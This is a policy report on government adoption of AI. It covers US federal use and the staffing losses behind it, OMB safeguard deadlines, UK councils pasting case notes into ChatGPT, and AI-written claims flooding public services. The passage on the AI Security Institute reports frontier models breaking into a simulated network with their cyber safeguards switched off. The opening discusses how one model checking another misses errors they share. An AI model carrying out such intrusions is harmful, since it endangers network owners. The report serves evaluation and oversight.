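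A model used to check another can also miss mistakes that both would make. Suppose a model summarises 10,000 case files and gets 500 wrong. A second model that catches 90% of mistakes would leave 50. But if half the mistakes come from an error both models make, the second will miss those 250 and catch 225 of the rest, leaving 275. An official who read a random sample of the files could find the shared error, but only if they had learned the rules from a source other than the models.

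Nevada's unemployment appeals could have this problem. According to the Roosevelt Institute, the state was developing a tool in 2025 for a backlog of 40,000 cases. It would transcribe each hearing, summarise the evidence and recommend a decision, which a human reviewer would approve or override. A state official described it as partly a training tool, because it finds laws that reviewers may not know. Reviewers may well learn from it, but those who know a rule only from the tool cannot tell when the tool has it wrong. A chatbot for case managers in Los Angeles reduces this risk by linking its answers to the official documents, including a 417-page handbook.

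It is hard to predict how well a model will do such work. In *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) examined 1,304 papers on benchmarks (standard tests) for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with little supervision. They looked for benchmarks that cover a whole process, use realistic public-sector tasks, and report cost and fairness as well as accuracy. No benchmark met all their criteria. An agency can write its own test from closed cases if it has staff who know the right answers.

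### Where American agencies use AI

US federal agencies reported more than 3,600 uses of AI in 2025, 69% more than in 2024 and five times as many as in 2023, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). Some of the growth came from clearer reporting instructions. The count is rough because some agencies listed ordinary statistics programs and others did not. It leaves out the Department of Defense and the work of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team.

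Five large agencies reported more than half of the uses. On average, a large agency reported 211, a midsize one 48 and a small one five. A small agency with five systems may find it hard to justify hiring a specialist to oversee them. Nearly 60% of the uses with a known status were still in testing or at an earlier stage, so many of the effects on staff are probably yet to come.

Contractors had built or helped to build 63% of the roughly 1,600 systems whose developers agencies identified. In-house work and contracting were about even for systems not yet in use, but contractors had taken part in 72% of those in full use. Brookings suggests that agencies may be gaining the capacity to build more of their newer systems, or that they may be able to build a prototype but need a supplier to run it at scale. Following individual projects over time would show which explanation is right, but some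 agencies don't give their projects permanent identification numbers.

Lewis (2026) argues in *AI in government*, also for the Niskanen Center, that outsourcing most federal IT work tends to leave suppliers to define the problems that the technology should solve. Pahlka similarly observes that officials who don't know what they would use AI for ask their vendors, and the conversation turns to a new contract rather than a new employee. An agency that relies on a supplier to define the problem will also struggle to judge whether the supplier has solved it.

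### Recruits who were easy to dismiss

The federal government has advertised more than 56,000 technical jobs since 2016, and just under 3% of the advertisements mentioned AI. The Biden administration tried to recruit more specialists, and agencies posted 318 AI advertisements in 2024, about 8% of the year's technical jobs. Brookings found only 160 advertisements for full-time roles requiring AI expertise posted between the start of 2025 and its report in April 2026.

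Many of the new recruits were also easy to dismiss, because federal employees have weaker job protection during a probationary period of up to three years. At least a quarter of the AI job advertisements dated from 2024 or later, so many of the people hired would still have been on probation when the Trump administration began cutting staff in early 2025. Brookings could not determine how many lost their jobs.

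The government also closed 18F, a team inside the General Services Administration that helped other agencies build and buy software. A similar team, the US Digital Service, became the US DOGE Service, and some of its technologists left. Because both teams worked for other agencies, an agency could lose technical help without any change in its own staffing figures.

*Challenges of the Chainsaw Approach to Public Sector Automation* (The Regulatory Review, 2025) points out that agencies' early experiments with AI suffered from a lack of technical expertise. It warns that agencies now face the opposite problem, because they are losing people who know the subjects they regulate. Judging by the figures on AI specialists, agencies may be losing technical expertise as well.

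These people left because the administration chose to cut staff, not because AI made their jobs unnecessary, although the administration explicitly linked the cuts to AI. It is too early to say whether the loss will last. The new US Tech Force brings specialists into government for two years, which can add technical knowledge quickly, but many may leave soon after learning how an agency's systems work.

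Some of the remaining staff also have less protection from dismissal. Caputo cites a February 2026 rule that lets the government reclassify certain career posts and dismiss the people in them at will. An official in such a post may hesitate to report a fault in a system the administration favours.

### The April 2026 deadline

OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memo from the White House budget office, tells agencies to adopt AI faster and sets rules for "high-impact" systems. According to the National Law Review, a system is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety, among other things. Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it for harm and train the staff who work with it. They must also provide fail-safes and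 ways for people to appeal and for users to give feedback. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to meet these requirements or stop using the system.

According to Brookings, required information about safeguards was missing earlier in the year for more than 85% of the high-impact systems in use. After the deadline, FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reported on an inquiry to 28 agencies. It described 15 agencies by name but did not give the total number that complied.

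| Position after the deadline | Agencies |
|---|---|
| Said they had complied, and their published lists agreed | Labor, Veterans Affairs |
| Some safeguards still missing or undocumented | State, NASA, Environmental Protection Agency |
| Reclassified both high-impact systems in use as not high-impact | Energy |
| Had identified no high-impact systems | National Science Foundation, Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Small Business Administration |
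| Published a list without risk levels | General Services Administration |
| No updated list and no reply | Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Commerce, Transportation |

An agency may complete an entry without having tested its system well, or leave one blank despite having done testing. NASA said the proper guardrails were in place for its one high-impact system, but its list showed that monitoring was still in development and that nobody had completed an independent review. The deadline had some effect. Veterans Affairs documented safeguards for 90 systems and withdrew or retired four others. Homeland Security, whose systems include a face-matching app for law enforcement, had been under a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days.

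The definition of high-impact also became narrower. The Biden administration's rules covered AI that controlled or significantly influenced an outcome, while the current rules cover AI that is a principal basis for it. Brookings could trace about 207 of the systems that agencies had flagged in 2024. In 2025, agencies still labelled 175 of them high-impact and downgraded 32, including nine that the Justice Department used for law enforcement. Agencies downgraded more than half of the 32 because the AI was not the principal basis for a decision.

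That reasoning could leave out many uses of generative AI. If a caseworker decides a claim after reading an AI summary, the agency can say that the caseworker's judgement was the principal basis for the decision. But the caseworker may never learn a fact that the summary omitted. The Energy Department's two reclassified systems were Microsoft's Copilot assistant and a tool for building similar assistants. Reclassifying them seems reasonable if staff use them to draft emails, but much less so if staff use them to summarise evidence.

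### ChatGPT in British councils

In the United Kingdom, central government sets most AI policy, but local councils deliver most public services. In *Fault Lines*, Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026) studied this gap through 17 interviews with policymakers, practitioners and others in mid-2025. They focused on support for children with special educational needs and disabilities, where the law requires an individual plan for each child.

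The central government wants the public sector to pilot and expand AI rapidly. In a 2025 survey by the Local Government Association, 95% of councils were using or exploring generative AI. Guidance for civil servants had prohibited putting personal data into public AI tools. Interviewees said council staff were nevertheless secretly pasting sensitive case notes into ChatGPT, and one reported well over a thousand users a month on a council's network. Another said the council's AI policy was full of jargon and hard for staff to find.

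Secret use is a problem for oversight as well as privacy. If a social worker uses a personal account, the council has no record of what the model received or wrote, so nobody can trace a later mistake to the model. Approved tools can also make serious errors. In one council, a social worker asked Copilot to summarise an assessment, and the summary described something completely different. The social worker caught the error by reading the summary carefully. An interviewee thought the person being assessed might otherwise have received the wrong care plan.

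Councils have few specialists to prevent such mistakes. One interviewee cited the government's 2025 State of digital government review, which found that people with a digital, data or technology background made up 2% of the workforce in the local public sector and 6% in the public sector overall. Interviewees said councils struggled to recruit and keep AI specialists because private companies paid more.

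They also described dependence on a few suppliers that were slow to act on councils' requests. Microsoft has won contracts worth more than £1 billion since 2018, nearly three times as much as Palantir, the second-largest supplier in Lyu and colleagues' comparison. These figures show how concentrated the market is, but not how much digital work is outsourced, because a council can buy Microsoft's software and still employ its own developers.

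Councils also rarely discussed error rates, repeated work or appeals when they assessed AI. They tended to describe its benefits as hours saved, which are hard to turn into a smaller budget. The researchers interviewed only 17 people, some of whom they found through their own contacts, so the findings cannot show how common these problems are. But the interviews suggest that many councils never had enough technical staff, rather than that they lost them because of AI. Interviewees said that councils working with universities were making faster progress, and that some had built their own tools for children's needs.

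### Britain's expert testers

The UK's central government has deliberately built up technical expertise in at least one body. In 2023 it created what is now the AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the science and technology department, and recruited researchers from AI companies and universities. The institute tests the most capable AI models, including for dangerous abilities.

AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The testers had reviewed its security design and planted no weakness for the models to find. Both OpenAI models broke in on every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest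 run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing.

AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. A real attack would therefore be harder, but progress has been fast. A model first broke into AISI's small, weakly defended network only in April. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cybersecurity agency, responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now.

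The same ability could help governments find faults in their own software. A model that can work out how an unfamiliar network behaves can probably also trace how an old benefits program reaches a decision. But while a successful break-in is enough to show that a network is vulnerable, confirming that a benefits decision was wrong requires someone who knows the rules.

It is unclear how much of AISI's expertise reaches the departments and councils that use AI. The cyber results give a council reason to protect its network, but they do not show whether Copilot leaves important facts out of a care assessment. AISI could design a shared test for such omissions, and councils could supply closed cases and social workers who know the right answers. AISI also depends on AI companies to some extent, since it presumably needed OpenAI's help to switch off the safeguards.

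### Does a government have to use AI to oversee it?

In *The AI Adoption Gap*, a report for the research organisation Forethought, Vaintrob (2025) argues that the US government has to adopt AI steadily. If companies adopt it much faster, regulators may be unable to follow what those companies are doing, and agencies without experienced staff will find it hard to judge their suppliers. Delay also makes hasty adoption more likely, because an agency that has to automate in a crisis has less time for testing and training. Vaintrob warns that with hasty adoption, unreliable systems could fail badly, suppliers could gain influence over decisions, and heavy reliance on AI could weaken the government's oversight of AI companies.

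Reported government uses of AI rose by 69% in 2025 while agencies were losing specialists. This looks more like the hasty adoption Vaintrob feared than the continued slow adoption Vaintrob expected.

Overseeing AI seems to require hands-on experience with it. AISI could not have measured what the models can do without running them, and Brazil's auditors learned how far to trust ALICE's alerts by checking them. But neither had to let AI decide anyone's benefits. Dutch auditors found weaknesses in government algorithms using a checklist. Governments can therefore learn a great deal by testing and auditing AI before they depend on it.

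Pahlka puts competence first and worries that more rules will hinder it. US cybersecurity law, for example, lists about 300 security measures and lets software teams choose the ones that suit their project, but in practice teams often have to implement all of them. Several layers of managers must approve each launch, few of them can judge which measures matter, and nobody wants to take the blame for leaving one out. The extra work can take months or years and leaves less time for testing, which would do more for security. Pahlka expected safeguards for AI to become just as rigid and to stop useful projects.

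That has not happened on a large scale. Adoption accelerated, and agencies missed the deadline for the safeguards or narrowed the list of systems that needed them. OMB had also replaced the guidance that Pahlka criticised with guidance that puts more emphasis on speed. The gaps do fit Pahlka's other argument, that agencies lack the people to do what the rules require. Veterans Affairs documented safeguards for 90 systems, so it is possible for a large agency to meet the requirements.

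Pahlka also compares two projects to show the value of in-house skill. An internal team at the tax agency built a free filing tool, and 90% of the users surveyed rated it excellent or above average. The Department of Education relied on traditional contracts for a new student aid form and badly mishandled its launch. However, the tax tool was a small pilot for people on low incomes, which is easier to get right than a national form.

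The Roosevelt Institute is more concerned about the workers who remain. When chatbots answer the easy questions, staff get the complicated ones, often from people who are already frustrated. Staff must also correct the software's mistakes, as in Indiana and Canada. If a chatbot also conducts the interview, the caseworker misses a conversation that might have revealed an error.

The evidence that AI increases the staff's total workload is weaker. The institute cites a survey in which more than three quarters of workers said AI had added to their work in at least one way, but someone who spends ten minutes checking a draft that saved an hour could truthfully say the same. Lyu and colleagues' interviewees mentioned time saved and a better work-life balance alongside their worries. In 2025, Pennsylvania's governor and a union of state benefits workers announced a group that will evaluate AI from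 the workers' point of view, a possible safeguard for staff.

### Claims written with AI

Members of the public also use AI, which can explain the rules, draft an appeal or write a legal argument, making it much easier to ask the government for something. In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) studied cases in which this may have overloaded a public service. They used a language model to help scan 12 countries and checked the results by hand. The search suggested 2,288 services, from which 84 cases in 11 jurisdictions met their criteria. These included a public statement from officials or another reputable source that AI had contributed to a surge in requests.

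Some German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, received 55% more cases in 2025 and largely blamed AI-generated claims. Some of the letters ran to more than 4,000 pages. In Brazil, people used AI to forge medical certificates and claim disability benefit from INSS, the social security agency. Researchers examined 84 cases and found that the main cause in 87% of them was easily produced, legally sophisticated text. People still submitted the text themselves, and the researchers found no clear cases of agents working through government websites on their own. Agents should soon be able to fill in benefits forms, since some models can already spend five hours breaking into a network.

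Requests became longer or more complicated in 90% of the cases and more numerous in 60%, and both happened in 50%. The two effects multiply, so if an office receives twice as many appeals and each takes 50% longer to read, it needs three times as many hours to read them all.

These figures do not show how much of the extra work AI caused. Some of the increases began before ChatGPT appeared, and an office with a backlog has a reason to blame AI rather than its own staffing. Schmitz and colleagues found moderate strain so far and think governments will be able to stop most surges. They expect the greatest near-term risk where a successful claim is worth a lot of money and complicated paperwork once discouraged people from filing, as in courts and tax offices.

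Governments had responded in just over half the cases. In 21 they introduced AI tools, for example to detect forged certificates, and in 14 they made it harder to submit a request. Australia considered bringing back fees for freedom of information requests. Fees and in-person appointments work quickly, but they deter poor people most and could hide the government's own mistakes by discouraging appeals and complaints. With cheap help to draft an appeal, more people might have challenged their Robodebt notices.

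Schmitz and colleagues recommend that governments identify their most exposed services now, check which responses are legal, and add digital identity checks to those services. An identity check lets an office limit each person to a reasonable number of requests without charging a fee. To avoid wrongful exclusions like those in Jharkhand, the office also needs staff who can accept a claim when the check fails.
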